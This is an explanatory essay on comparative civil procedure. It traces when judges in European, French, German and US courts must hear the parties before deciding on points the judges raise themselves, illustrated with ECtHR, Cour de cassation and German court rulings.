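# The adversarial principle and the ban on surprise decisions: when judges must hear the parties on points they raise themselves

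## Why a judge who raises a new point must first put it to the parties

A judge in a civil case sometimes decides on a rule, a fact or a document that neither side mentioned. This is an ordinary part of judging in much of continental Europe, but the adversarial principle requires that the parties be able to know and discuss everything that may influence the decision, including whatever the judge adds. ELI-UNIDROIT's *The European Rules of Civil Procedure* (2021), a model code for European legislators, flatly prohibits judges from deciding issues that the parties could not address. Lawyers call a judgment a surprise decision when it rests on a point that the parties had no reason to expect and no chance to discuss, not merely when a party loses unexpectedly.

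Two women from Varna, in Bulgaria, lost their claim to a flat through such a decision. Their family had to sell it in 1974 because they owned another home, and in 1994 the women sued the buyers' children to get it back. They argued that the sellers had never truly consented, that the municipality had broken the rules of procedure, and that the buyers had not qualified for the flat. The defendants replied that the sale was lawful. Two courts found for the women. In December 1997 the Supreme Court of Cassation rejected all the defendants' arguments about the sale but gave final judgment for them on the basis of adverse possession, the rule by which a person who holds property as owner for long enough (ten years in Bulgaria) acquires it. The defendants had remarked at the end of their written pleadings in the first court that they had lived in the flat for more than twenty years, and the Supreme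 Court read this as a defence of adverse possession. No one had debated adverse possession at any stage, and Bulgarian law barred courts from applying it unless a party asked them to.

In *Prikyan et Angelova c. Bulgarie* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found that the women had not had a fair hearing. The Bulgarian government had objected that they could have answered the remark about the twenty years when it first appeared. The Court disagreed because the defendants had never clearly raised the defence, and claimants have no reason to raise a point that would defeat their own claim.

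### Who supplies what in a civil case

The parties decide whether to sue, whom to sue and for what, and they may settle or withdraw. This freedom is known as party disposition. The ELI-UNIDROIT commentary on the model code explains that citizens in a free society have no obligation to enforce even mandatory law. The parties also supply most of the facts. They offer evidence too, but many courts may look for more. The Czech Constitutional Court, for instance, may by statute take evidence that no party proposed.

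The maxim *iura novit curia* ("the court knows the law") goes back to medieval commentators on Roman law. Under it, the parties bring the facts and the judge finds the law, so the parties need not plead or prove the rules that apply to their dispute. This is why continental judges may add grounds on their own initiative. A ground (*moyen* in French) is a legal reason, together with the facts it rests on, that can support a decision.

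The usual justification for letting judges raise points of law themselves is that the law applies whether or not a lawyer remembered it. If judges could use only what was in the pleadings, a badly represented party would lose a case that the law entitled them to win, and the parties could together avoid a mandatory rule by not pleading it. *Iura Novit Curia* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2016) reports that the committee reviewing the award in *Caratube v. Kazakhstan*, an investment arbitration, described a tribunal's right, and perhaps its duty, to apply law that inept pleadings had missed. The committee treated the parties' right to be heard as a second principle of equal standing.

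The contrast with common-law countries is real but easy to exaggerate. An English judge will refuse to enforce an illegal contract even if neither side mentions the illegality, and a continental judge generally may not introduce a point that would need new facts.

### Four things a judge can add

The clearest example of a point a judge might add is a legal rule. *A surprise court decision*, a commentary by the Dutch law firm BarentsKrans, discusses a court of appeal that allowed a claim for the return of money by applying Article 3:40(1) of the Dutch Civil Code, under which a contract contrary to good morals or public order is void. Dutch procedural law lets courts supplement the legal grounds that the parties put forward, so the court could draw on its own knowledge of the law. The problem was that it gave the parties no opportunity to adjust their arguments.

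A judge can also change the legal classification of the facts without changing the facts themselves. Suppose a claimant sues to recover a loan, both sides agree that the money changed hands, and the judge concludes that it was a gift. The judge has added no facts, but each legal category has its own conditions, time limits and defences, and the parties have prepared for the wrong ones. The Bulgarian court did something close to this when it treated a remark about years of residence as a defence, though it also introduced a rule that nobody had pleaded. Real cases often involve both a reclassification and a new rule.

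A judge may also rely on a fact that is in the file but that neither party has used. In *Colloredo Mansfeldová v. the Czech Republic*, a property dispute that also reached Strasbourg, the Czech courts treated a 1947 decision as a key element on the facts, though nobody had read it out at the hearings or otherwise raised it with the parties. Even a careful lawyer who has read the whole file does not know which parts of it the judge considers decisive.

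Finally, the judge may obtain evidence from outside sources. *Krčmář and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2000) is the standard example. The heirs of a family company in Rakovník wanted back a business that the state had nationalised after the war. A 1945 decree covered margarine producers with more than 150 employees. The heirs argued that if the company fell below that number, it must have been nationalised under a later law, within the period open to restitution. The former owners put the average number of people working in margarine production at 117.3, while the company's trade union council put it at 204.3. The Constitutional Court requested documents from three archives and two ministries, did not show them to the parties, and concluded from them that the company had met the threshold. The European Court of Human Rights held that collecting the documents was compatible with a fair hearing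 but withholding them from the parties was not. It made little difference that a judge had mentioned the figure of 204 at the hearing, because a party must be able to comment on the existence, contents and authenticity of the evidence itself.

When a judge relies on something new without telling the parties, their loss depends on what the judge has added. Lawyers can look up a rule of law and may already have had it in mind. But they may not suspect the existence of a document that the court obtained privately from an archive, and they cannot test it until they see it.

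### A limit on the power

The European Court of Human Rights did not object in either the Bulgarian or the Czech case to a court's power to raise points itself. Bulgaria's Supreme Court of Cassation had a duty to check of its own motion whether the judgments below were lawful, and the Strasbourg court faulted it only for giving the applicants no chance to argue against the points it had chosen. The adversarial principle therefore allows judges to raise new points but regulates how they do so. A state can restrict the power further, as Bulgaria did for its own reasons. A reform that took effect in 1998 confined cassation to the grounds that the parties raise, and the Committee of Ministers' *Prikyan and Angelova against Bulgaria* (2011), the resolution that closed supervision of the case, records the same limit in the code of 2007.

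The adversarial principle is different from an adversarial *system* of trial, in which the parties frame the questions and the judge chooses between their answers. American courts call this division of labour the principle of party presentation, and the Supreme Court has lately been active in enforcing it. In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), a man convicted of murder complained that his lawyer had failed to question the whole jury after one juror visited the crime scene alone. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial because of the combined failures of the juror, judge and attorney. The Supreme Court reversed because the man had not made that argument.

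The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the same appeals court again in May 2026, in an opinion published with its *Order List* (2026). An association of immigration judges had challenged a policy on their public speeches. Both sides accepted that a federal statute sends covered complaints to an administrative board, and disputed only whether this complaint was covered. The appeals court agreed that it was, but then asked whether the statute still worked as Congress had intended, given the present state of the board. The Supreme Court noted that neither side had had a chance to address that question, which is the objection a French or German lawyer would make, but it objected mainly that the appeals court had decided a different case from the one before it. Asking the parties for further briefs will usually cure a breach of the adversarial principle, but under the principle of party presentation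 the judge may have no right to ask for them.

The ban on awarding more than a party claimed (*ne ultra petita*) limits the outcome and is separate from the duty to hear the parties. If a claimant asks for 10,000 euros and the judge believes that 15,000 are due, the judge may award only 10,000, even if the parties have thoroughly discussed the larger sum. A similar limit was disputed at the Strasbourg court in *Grosam v. the Czech Republic*. Bobek and Kosar (2023), in *Please Disregard Us*, accuse the court of having invented a case. Dissenting judges, whose opinion the legal database Lexploria reproduces, maintained that the applicant's complaint sets the limits of what the court may examine. Inviting the parties to comment would not meet that objection, because the dissenting judges objected to the court taking up the matter at all.

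Equality of arms, which is also part of a fair hearing, requires that neither party suffer a substantial disadvantage against its opponent. The women in Varna failed on this ground because neither side had been able to comment on adverse possession, so the court had treated both alike. The heirs in *Krčmář* also failed on it, because the court had not given the archive documents to any party. Both sets of applicants won on the adversarial principle, which a court can breach even when it denies all parties the chance to comment.

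### What a hearing is for

The most practical argument is that judges working alone make mistakes that the parties would catch. The women in Varna maintained that living somewhere for twenty years does not prove an intention to hold as owner, which adverse possession requires as well as physical occupation. Bulgarian law had also contained a provision that excluded adverse possession where it would let a buyer get round the statutory restrictions on buying property. The Supreme Court considered and dismissed that provision without hearing argument from the people with most reason to rely on it. In *Krčmář* the missing argument was about arithmetic. A witness in the first court had said that the trade union council used a wrong ratio of administrative staff to workers, which would have inflated its total. Neither example proves that the court got the result wrong, but both show that the parties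 had relevant arguments that the court never received. Psychologists have tested by experiment how far hearing both sides improves a decision.

The right to be heard does not seem to depend on having a winning argument, so preventing error is not the only reason for it. The European Court of Human Rights expressly declined to assess whether the women's submissions would have succeeded; it was enough that the question deserved a debate. That makes better sense if a hearing is also owed to people whose home or livelihood is at stake. ELI-UNIDROIT similarly calls the hearing a constitutive element of procedural justice and makes the court responsible for ensuring it, whether or not a party asks. Where a point is so clear that nothing could be said against it, a hearing would prevent no error, and respect for the parties is the only reason to hold one.

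Raising a new point can also threaten the judge's impartiality. The judge is the point's only advocate until others speak, and will also rule on it. New points usually favour one side. The women from Varna complained that the Supreme Court had stopped acting as arbiter and become the other side's assistant. An invitation to respond lets the disadvantaged party try to persuade the judge before the judge settles on a view, but it does not undo the help the other side has already received, and may make that help more visible. Anyone who thinks the threat to impartiality is the most serious problem has reason to prefer the American solution, or a specific ban like the Bulgarian one on courts raising adverse possession themselves.

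The last argument is that parties accept a result more readily when they have been heard. In *Krčmář* the European Court of Human Rights said that the applicants' confidence in the workings of constitutional justice was at stake, and that this confidence depended on their being able to express their views on every document in the file. This is plausible, but the Court assumed it and cited no evidence of how litigants react. A party who loses after a full debate may be as bitter as one who was not heard, but can at least see that the court had their answer.

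### Delay, cost and the judge's own business

Consulting the parties takes time. Judges often notice a new point only while drafting the judgment, and must then stop, write to the parties and wait for their replies. The Bulgarian court could have reopened the debate or sent the case back to the regional court, but either would have prolonged a dispute that had already lasted three and a half years. Lawyers also charge for the extra round. The model code calls for costs proportionate to the amount in dispute, the complexity of the case and its importance, and it requires reasons only on substantial issues, so courts need not discuss plainly irrelevant points. Its prohibition on deciding unaddressed issues has no similar exception for small cases. However, the prohibition covers only points on which the decision rests, which should spare courts many unnecessary letters.

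A more principled objection is that, under *iura novit curia*, law is the judge's business alone, so there is no reason to consult the parties about it. Swedish arbitration law leans this way. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrators Applying the Law* (2022), the Svea Court of Appeal in Stockholm has confirmed that the parties' right to be heard relates primarily to facts, and that arbitrators may generally apply whichever rule they think fits the facts invoked. *Iura Novit Curia and the Right to Be Heard in International Arbitration*, a study of recent Swiss case law, describes much the same starting point in Switzerland. Both systems make an exception for surprise. The Swiss exception covers a rule that the parties neither invoked nor could have anticipated as relevant. The objection therefore narrows the duty to hear the parties but does not remove it. It also assumes that law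 and fact can be cleanly separated, which was not so in Varna, where a new rule made the occupiers' intentions relevant for the first time.

Lawyers who accept the duty still disagree about when a court must put a point to the parties before relying on it. Article 16 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, which French Business Law's *Article 14 of the French Code of civil procedure* reproduces in English, requires judges to observe the adversarial principle themselves in all circumstances. Article 103(1) of the German Basic Law, the country's constitution, guarantees the right to be heard, which lets the parties address both facts and law before judgment. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing in general terms, and the European Court of Human Rights has had to work out case by case what that requires of a judge who raises a new point.

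## When French law requires a hearing: any ground the judge raises

A French civil judge who raises a ground of law of their own motion must first invite the parties to comment on it, however obvious it is. French courts do not ask, as German courts do, whether a careful party should have expected the point.

### The three paragraphs of Article 16

The first paragraph of Article 16 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires judges to enforce the adversarial principle between the parties and to observe it themselves. A judge enforces the principle by disregarding a document that one side has kept from the other, and observes it by writing to both sides about a rule that neither has pleaded. The duty to observe it is more recent, and the government at one point removed it from the code.

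Under the next paragraph of the article, as translated in French Business Law's *Article 16*, the judge may rely on the parties' pleas, explanations and documents only if the parties have been able to debate them. They need only have had the chance to do so, so a party who receives the other side's argument in good time and ignores it has no complaint.

The code requires more when the judge raises a ground of law. The last paragraph forbids the judge to base a decision on such a ground without first inviting the parties to present their observations, though they do not have to reply.

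That paragraph mentions only law; facts come under Article 7, which forbids judges to base a decision on facts that are not in the debate. Brus (2014), in *Le principe dispositif et le procès civil*, a doctoral thesis on the parties' control of civil litigation, quotes the earlier scholar Vizioz for the classic example of a judge who uses facts learned privately, where the parties could not check them. The rule is less clear for a fact that is in the file but that no party has used, because Article 7 also lets judges consider facts within the debate that no party specifically invoked. A party surprised by such a fact must rely on the general duty in the opening paragraph or show that the judge used the fact to support a new ground of law.

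### How judges came under the principle

Under the Code of Civil Procedure of 1806, the adversarial principle bound only the parties. Lawyers reasoned that it governed what the parties owed each other and so did not apply to the judge, who is not a party. The principle later came to bind judges too, a change Brus links to the growth of their powers over the conduct of a case.

A decree of 9 September 1971 was the first to require judges to hear the parties on grounds of law that the judges raised themselves. It exempted grounds of public policy (*ordre public*), which rest on rules so important that the parties cannot waive them. A decree of 20 July 1972 removed this exception. The exception had some logic, since a judge must apply these rules whatever the parties want, but the parties can still dispute whether such a rule covers their facts.

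Under the new Code of Civil Procedure, which the government issued by decree on 5 December 1975, judges still had to make the parties observe the principle but no longer had to observe it themselves, and could again decide on points of law that nobody had discussed. According to Brus, legal scholars objected strongly. One of them, Bénabent, wrote an article in 1977 on grounds that judges raise in secret. The Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, which reviews questions of law and does not retry the facts, also seems to have resisted the change. In July 1978, in a case about a ground that mixed fact and law, its second civil chamber gave the new text the same force as the old one.

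Because French civil procedure is set by government decree and not by statute, opponents were able to challenge it before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. On 12 October 1979, in a case named after a lawyers' association, the *Rassemblement des nouveaux avocats de France*, the Conseil d'État annulled the part of Article 16 that had released judges from the duty. It relied on the equality of citizens before the courts. Brus explains that without a general duty, some litigants could debate the judge's point and others could not, depending on their judge.

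The argument continued after the annulment. The Conseil d'État required a hearing on grounds of pure law, which need no new facts, but not on grounds of public policy, which restored the exception of 1971. The chambers of the Cour de cassation disagreed with each other. A decree of 12 May 1981 then gave Article 16 its lasting form, with no exception. According to Cadiet, a scholar of civil procedure, the same decree added the code's books on particular subjects and on arbitration.

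Two months later, on 10 July 1981, a mixed chamber, made up of judges from several chambers of the Cour de cassation, gave three rulings to the same effect. In one of them (Cour de cassation, 1981, no. 77-10.745), a debtor named Casalta had appealed against a judgment that put his assets into liquidation. He named only the liquidator as his opponent, not the bank that had asked for the liquidation. The Paris court of appeal held on its own initiative that the appeal was inadmissible because he had to bring in everyone concerned. The mixed chamber quashed that decision and sent the case back because the appeal court had not invited the parties' comments.

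Another of the rulings, the Cour de cassation's *Ch. mixte 10 juill. 1981* (1981), dealt directly with public policy. Two creditors were suing a company for fees, and it went into liquidation during the appeal. Under a 1967 law, liquidation automatically suspended individual claims of this kind. The appeal court noted that the law was a matter of public policy and declared the claims inadmissible. The mixed chamber quashed that judgment too, for the same reason as in Casalta's case. Both disputes were old enough to fall under the 1972 wording of the rule, so the judges did not need the new decree to reach this result.

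### Which grounds a French judge may raise

Article 16 regulates how a judge raises a ground, while other rules determine which grounds are available. Roccati (2019), in *Le renforcement de l'office du juge*, sorts grounds into those a judge must raise, may raise and may not raise. A judge must raise certain procedural bars of public policy, such as a missed deadline for appealing. A judge may raise a claimant's lack of standing, or the fact that a court has already decided the matter. A judge may not raise the expiry of the limitation period for suing, which the Civil Code leaves to the party who would benefit.

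On the merits, the full assembly of the Cour de cassation held in *Dauvin* (2007) that judges must give the facts their correct legal classification but, unless a special rule says otherwise, need not replace the legal basis on which a party has sued. Roccati reports two criticisms: the distinction is hard to apply because reclassifying facts and substituting one rule for another are the same kind of operation, and litigants with identical cases may fare differently because only some judges make the effort to find a better ground.

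The exceptions have since grown. In July 2017, a mixed chamber ruled on a dispute between a farmer and an agrochemical company over harm he had suffered when opening a treatment tank. It held that judges must apply the public policy rules of European Union law, such as liability for defective products, when the facts make them applicable. In July 2018, the Cour de cassation added the French statute on compensation for traffic accidents to the exceptions. An official report of 2018 proposed requiring judges to raise every applicable ground of law, but Roccati finds that the report's qualifications would have removed most of the proposal's effect.

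Judges must hear the parties on any ground they raise themselves, whether raising it is mandatory or optional. Each new obligation to raise a ground therefore also requires courts to invite the parties' comments more often. When raising a ground is optional, the duty to hear the parties may discourage judges from raising it, since a busy judge who notices a better argument for one side while drafting can avoid reopening the debate by leaving the argument out.

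### Whether the ground was already in the debate

Most disputes under Article 16 depend on whether the judge introduced the ground. The Cour de cassation looks at what the parties wrote, what they argued at any hearing, and whether the lower court's judgment shows that the court invited comments.

The Revue générale du droit discusses a ruling of 15 June 2016 about a patient whose dentist began rebuilding her teeth with prostheses in 2004. The work failed despite several attempts to repair it, and by late 2008 her mouth was in such poor condition that he referred her to a colleague. The court of first instance ordered the dentist and his insurer to compensate her. The Paris court of appeal found that he had given her poor dental treatment until the end of 2007, and that from January 2008 he had also failed to inform and advise her as her condition worsened. For this later failure, it awarded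 damages only for a 20 per cent loss of chance.

Loss of chance is compensation for a lost probability of a better result. If a patient's injury is worth 50,000 euros and proper advice would have given her a 20 per cent chance of avoiding it, she receives 10,000. Courts use the concept where nobody can say whether correct conduct would have prevented the harm. It helps a claimant who could not otherwise prove causation, but a claimant who might have proved it in full loses most of her damages.

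Neither the patient nor the dentist had mentioned loss of chance in their written arguments. The Cour de cassation quashed the judgment because the appeal court had reduced the damages on that basis without inviting the parties to address it. As the Revue générale du droit notes, an appeal court may limit damages in this way, but it must first ask the parties for comments and reopen the debate if necessary. The patient could then have argued that good advice would certainly have saved her teeth, or that her chances were much better than one in five.

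The same commentary lists conflicting earlier rulings on loss of chance. The Cour de cassation quashed similar reductions in April 2012 and July 2014. It let them stand in May 2007 and October 2012, reasoning that a court which finds a mere loss of chance is assessing facts that are necessarily in the debate. The commercial chamber took both positions within two years. One argument for letting the reductions stand is that a claimant always has to prove that the defendant's fault caused the harm, so a judge who finds only a 20 per cent connection could be said to have accepted a fifth of what the claimant alleged. The argument for quashing them is that loss of chance is a separate head of damage with its own conditions, and parties arguing about whether a dentist was at fault have no particular reason to produce evidence about percentages. The 2016 ruling follows the second view, which fits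 the text of Article 16 better, but a lawyer reading the earlier decisions could not have been sure of that result.

A ground can also be part of the debate even if the party who raised it had no right to. In no. 13-19.920 (Cour de cassation, 5 June 2014), a property company had appealed against a judgment in favour of a firm of bailiffs, who replied that the appeal was late. Under the rules of appeal procedure, the bailiffs should have made that objection to the judge who prepares the case for hearing, and the Lyon court of appeal held that they could no longer rely on it. The court then raised the lateness on its own initiative and declared the appeal inadmissible. The company argued that an inadmissible objection could not be part of the debate, so the court should have issued a fresh invitation to comment.

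The Cour de cassation rejected this argument because both sides had already addressed the lateness of the appeal. A party who knows that an objection has come too late may put less effort into answering it, and in another case that could be a reason for the judge to invite comments again. The company could not easily make that argument, since the Lyon court noted that it had not relied on the bailiffs' mistake. The ruling shows that Article 16 does not require judges to invite the parties to comment on a point they have already argued.

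### Hearings where one party is absent

In some French courts the procedure is oral, so the parties argue at the hearing and a later court has few written pleadings to show what they discussed. The Cour de cassation therefore normally presumes that the parties debated every ground the judgment relies on at the hearing. This presumption makes little sense if one of them was absent, and two rulings of 24 October 2024 deal with that situation.

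In the Cour de cassation's *Deuxième chambre civile — 24 octobre 2024* (2024), no. 22-15.908, a woman had asked for a disability pension. The national court that heard disability cases excused her from attending. It then raised the point that she had not first submitted her claim for a pension from 30 June 2020 to her sickness insurance fund, and declared that claim inadmissible. The Cour de cassation held that when a party was absent from an oral hearing, no one can presume that the parties debated a ground raised by the judge. Nothing in the judgment showed that the lower court had invited the woman to comment, so the Cour de cassation quashed the ruling on inadmissibility and sent that question to the Toulouse court of appeal.

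The other claimant was also absent but lost. According to the Cour de cassation's *Deuxième chambre civile — 24 octobre 2024* (2024), no. 22-18.471, he had paid a lawyer 600 euros and disputed the fee before the head of the local bar, who received the complaint in October 2018 and had four months to decide. If the head of the bar did not decide, the client had one more month to apply to the first president of the court of appeal. He applied in December 2020. He signed for the summons to the hearing but did not attend, without being excused. At the hearing the lawyer objected that the application was late, and the first president agreed. The client complained that there could have been no debate in his absence. The Cour de cassation answered that a proper summons had given him the chance to debate any ground that might come up at the hearing.

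The results differ because different paragraphs of Article 16 apply. The lawyer had raised the objection against his client, and an opportunity to debate is sufficient for grounds the parties raise. The court itself raised the objection to the pension claim, so it had to invite the parties to comment. Also, only the woman had been excused from attending. The rulings don't settle what happens when a judge raises a new ground against a party who was summoned but failed to come. The Cour de cassation stated its principle about presumptions broadly enough to protect such a party, but it mentioned that the woman had been excused when it applied the principle.

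### An invitation covers only the ground it names

A court that has invited comments on one point must still invite comments on any other point it raises before deciding on it. In the Cour de cassation's *Deuxième chambre civile — 23 mai 2024* (2024), a man had appealed after a lower court declined jurisdiction over his claim against a construction company. The Rennes court of appeal asked the parties about the special rules for appeals on jurisdiction and about whether his appeal had lapsed. It then declared the appeal inadmissible because he had asked for an urgent hearing date more than eight days after filing the appeal, and because the papers he served on the company did not seem to include a copy of that request.

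The company had never complained about the missing copy, and the court's letter had not mentioned it. The Cour de cassation held that this part of the reasoning breached Article 16. It also held that the eight-day limit did not apply, because the rules on jurisdiction appeals gave the man fifteen days from notification of the judgment, and he had met that deadline. Inviting the parties to comment makes a correct decision more likely, but the appeal court still made a mistake of law on a question close to the one it had put to them.

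A year later the same chamber dealt with a court that had not invited comments at all. In the Cour de cassation's *Deuxième chambre civile — 12 juin 2025* (2025), no. 22-24.115, a woman was suing her former lawyer for professional failings. She had lost at first instance and on appeal, but in 2019 the Cour de cassation quashed the appeal judgment and sent the case back. She then had to serve a document on her opponent within ten days of the registry's notice fixing a hearing. The registry sent a notice in September 2021 and replaced it in July 2022 because it contained an error. The Paris court of appeal counted the ten days from the faulty notice and declared that her case had lapsed, without asking the parties for comments.

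The Cour de cassation quashed this judgment on two independent grounds. The appeal court should have invited comments, and a notice that the registry had replaced could not start the ten-day period. The appeal court already knew about the replacement and had dismissed it as irrelevant, so the woman could not have told it anything new about the facts, but she could have argued about their legal effect, on which she was right. Her case went back to Paris almost ten years after the first judgment.

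### Administrative courts

Article 16 does not apply in the administrative courts, which hear most disputes between citizens and public authorities. There, the parties exchanged written arguments before a hearing at which a member of the court, known as the government commissioner, gave an opinion on the case. A text from the Sénat's 1979–80 session criticized commissioners who used this opinion to raise new points, such as the court's lack of jurisdiction. Because nobody could contest the opinion, a mistaken one might lead the court into error and force the parties to appeal to the Conseil d'État to correct it.

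A decree of 22 January 1992 required administrative courts to give notice of the grounds they raise. The Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers' union, had already challenged the older code, partly because it contained no such duty. The Conseil d'Etat rejected the challenge in 1996, holding that no statute, and no general principle binding on the government, obliged a court to tell the parties that it might decide on a ground it had raised itself.

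This seems inconsistent with the 1979 annulment, when the same court struck down a decree because it released civil judges from a very similar duty. The exception for public policy probably explains the difference. Administrative judges may generally raise only public policy grounds of their own motion, and the Conseil d'État had declined to require a hearing on those grounds in civil cases. The duty is less secure in administrative courts because it rests on a decree that, under the 1996 reasoning, the government could repeal without breaching any general principle of French law. Article 6 of the European Convention would still apply.

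The duty is now in Article R. 611-7 of the Code of Administrative Justice. When a decision seems likely to rest on a ground that the court has raised, the presiding judge must inform the parties before the hearing and set a deadline for their comments, even if the written stage has closed. This is more specific than Article 16, which does not specify who must inform the parties or when. Article L5 of the same code is a broader rule with the rank of a statute, and it provides that the investigation of cases is adversarial (Legifrance, *Code de justice administrative*, 2018).

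R. 611-7 has exceptions that Article 16 lacks. It does not apply when a judge disposes of an application by a summary order, for example because the application is manifestly inadmissible, or when the outcome is already certain from the application itself. In its 1996 decision, the Conseil d'État interpreted an earlier rule on cases with a certain outcome as allowing courts to leave the defendant out of the proceedings only where the decision could not harm the defendant, as when the court rejects the claim. This is reasonable for the defendant, but the exception also lets a court summarily reject the claimant's application on a ground the claimant has never seen.

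The Conseil d'État accepted a further limit for urgent matters. An administrative court of appeal could suspend an interim measure immediately, without first hearing the party it benefited, because the suspension was temporary and decided no question of law or fact.

### The Cour de cassation's own grounds

The Cour de cassation also raises grounds that the parties have missed. It may quash a judgment for an error that the appellant did not notice, or uphold one by substitution of grounds, which means replacing the lower court's faulty reason with a correct one that supports the same result. In both situations, Article 1015 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires the presiding judge to tell the parties which ground the court is considering and set a time for their observations.

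The Cour de cassation (2017) used this procedure in case no. 15-26.646, which concerned a bailiff who had evicted the occupants of a house in 2003. He demanded 13,639.73 euros from the owner and refused to return the keys until he was paid. The courts later fixed the sum owed at 1,633.40 euros, and he returned the keys in June 2007 after a court ordered him to. By then, squatters and thieves had damaged the house. The owner claimed the cost of repairs and lost rent, arguing that whoever retains a property as security must look after it. The Paris court of appeal rejected the claim, finding that the bailiff had not caused the damage because the owner had been able to enter the house anyway.

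The Cour de cassation upheld the result for a different reason. A bailiff's right to retain something until payment depends on holding it, and holding the keys to a building does not amount to holding the building. This was a ground of pure law, so the court could substitute it without examining new facts. In the same judgment, it quashed another part of the appeal court's decision. The owner had asked for the inventory of furniture that the bailiff drew up during the eviction, and the appeal court had declared the request inadmissible because the owner had not made it at first instance and had no standing to make it. The appeal court had raised both objections itself without inviting comments on either.

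### Formalism and the case for a bright line

The rule can look like a mere formality. The woman who claimed a disability pension may well lose again in Toulouse, because inviting her to comment does not change the fact that she had not first applied to her insurance fund. A competent lawyer knows that appeals have deadlines and might reasonably expect a court to check them. In such cases, a missing invitation may do little more than give the losing party a way to prolong the dispute.

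However, a rule without exceptions is easy for judges to follow. A judge drafting a decision only needs to check whether a party has raised the ground. The judge does not have to guess what a careful lawyer would have foreseen, or predict whether the parties will have anything worthwhile to say, a prediction that is easy to get wrong. The Paris court of appeal, for example, saw no difficulty in counting ten days from a notice that the registry had withdrawn.

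The Cour de cassation can also check compliance with the rule easily, by comparing the written pleadings with the judgment and seeing whether the judgment records an invitation to comment. A test based on what the parties could have expected would suit the court poorly because it does not retry the facts. The 1979 reasoning also supports a uniform rule. If the duty exists to treat litigants equally, a judge should not have discretion to consult some and not others.

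In practice, it is not always clear whether the judge raised a ground. The rulings on loss of chance show that judges can disagree about whether a ground is new, and the law on oral hearings relies on a presumption about what was said at the hearing. However, these difficulties affect a limited number of cases. In most of the decisions since 1981, the lower court had found a procedural defect that nobody had mentioned, so there was no serious doubt about who had raised it.

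Brus, by contrast, criticises the Cour de cassation for using Article 16 too often. In a case of May 2009, the lower court had ruled on compensation for a harm although the parties had not claimed any for it. The appellants argued mainly that the court had gone beyond the dispute, contrary to Article 4 of the code, and only in the alternative that it had failed to hear them. The Cour de cassation quashed the judgment under Article 16. Brus considers this the wrong reason, because the parties had not debated the compensation only because nobody had claimed it. A judge who treats the failure to consult them as the only fault could conclude that inviting them to comment would have made the award lawful.

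## When German law requires a hearing: a point no careful party could foresee

The German constitution requires every court to tell the parties before it bases its judgment on a point neither side raised, but only if a conscientious and informed party would not have expected the point. Civil judges must also follow section 139(2) of the Code of Civil Procedure, which is stricter because it depends on what the parties actually missed, even if a better-prepared party would have found the point obvious.

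### The constitutional minimum

The Federal Constitutional Court, which can overturn other courts' decisions for violating the Basic Law, has never held that the right to be heard in Article 103(1) creates a general duty for judges to disclose their legal view before judgment. It does forbid surprise decisions, and the formula that German courts still use goes back to two rulings.

In BVerfGE 84, 188 (1991), the Constitutional Court held that a judge must give notice before demanding factual detail that even a conscientious and informed party had no reason to think necessary. A party who learns only from the judgment that the claim needed more facts is in much the same position as one whom the judge refused to hear. In BVerfGE 86, 133 (1992), the Court applied this reasoning to points of law, but it also held that judges need not discuss the law with the parties. Even where the law is disputed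 or difficult, the parties must identify and prepare for every tenable legal view.

If a statute has two defensible readings, a party who prepared for only one cannot complain when the court adopts the other. In October 2025, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest civil and criminal court, found no breach of the right to be heard in the case of a convicted man whose appeal it had rejected in a reasoned order two months earlier (*Wahrung des rechtlichen Gehörs durch das Gericht*, 2025). It explained that a court has no general duty to reveal its legal opinion in advance, even on a disputed question. A court also does not normally have to announce how it intends to weigh the evidence.

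A similar rule applies in the administrative courts. Under section 108(2) of their code, the VwGO, a judgment may rest only on facts and evidence on which the parties could comment. The section does not mention points of law, but the courts read it together with Article 103(1) and apply the same formula to those the parties could not foresee.

### What gives a party reason to expect a point

Whether a party should have expected a point depends largely on what has already happened in the case. One claimant challenged an official order to take part in a calculation exercise covering the data years 2019 to 2021. The Bavarian Higher Administrative Court refused leave to appeal for a reason that the first court had not adopted. The order had expired with the passage of time, so the claimant no longer had a legitimate interest in challenging it. The claimant should have asked the first court, at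 least in the alternative, to declare that the order had been unlawful, and could not add that request at the appeal stage.

The claimant then filed a hearing complaint, which asks a court to correct its own violation of the right to be heard. In VGH München's *Ablehnungsgesuch nach Erledigung des Rechtsstreits* (2025), the judges rejected it. They accepted that before a court refuses leave to appeal because the judgment was right for another reason, it must normally hear the appellant on that reason. But the claimant's lawyer had written in July 2023 that the obligation for those years had expired. The other side had also filed a Berlin judgment on the question, and the same lawyer had argued it in parallel cases. He therefore had to expect that the higher court might disagree with the lower court.

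The claimant objected that no court had ever reached this conclusion. The judges replied that other administrative courts' views did not bind them, and that departing from those views did not in itself oblige them to give notice. This answer is less convincing than the rest of their reasoning. If the claimant was right about the earlier rulings, its lawyer had seen the question come up several times without harm to his client, and so had some reason to treat it as harmless.

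A court that abandons settled case law is in a different position, because lawyers are entitled to build a case on it. Bußjäger (2021), a law professor at Innsbruck, quotes a commentary on the European Convention, according to which fairness probably calls for notice at least in that situation. A few lower-court rulings in parallel cases hardly amount to settled case law, so the Bavarian decision does not contradict the commentary.

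A court can avoid a surprise decision by telling the party beforehand which points it means to rely on. In 2025 a man complained to the Verfassungsgericht des Landes Brandenburg (2025), a state constitutional court, about the outcome of a rehabilitation case. On 6 March the judge in charge warned him that his complaint lacked adequate reasons. He replied on 24 March. Three days later the judge sent a second letter listing further points the court meant to rely on, and on 11 April the court rejected the complaint. The man called the added reasoning a surprise. The court answered that the second letter had set it out, and that he had not explained what he would have said in response.

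The second letter was important because the court had told him in the first where to direct his efforts. Under German law, a court that announces one view and then adopts another must tell the parties. Otherwise its first notice would mislead them and leave them worse off than if the court had written nothing.

The BGH did find a prohibited surprise decision in its *Gehörsrechtsverletzende Überraschungsentscheidung bei Abweichen von gutachterlichen Feststellungen* (2023). The appeal court in Hamm had departed from an expert's findings without warning the parties, so the BGH quashed the judgment and sent the case back. Judges may disagree with experts, but a party favoured by an expert's findings has no reason to offer more evidence or question the expert further until someone casts doubt on those findings. Unlike the Bavarian lawyer, who had seen the dangerous question on the file, the parties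 in Hamm had a file that suggested a different result.

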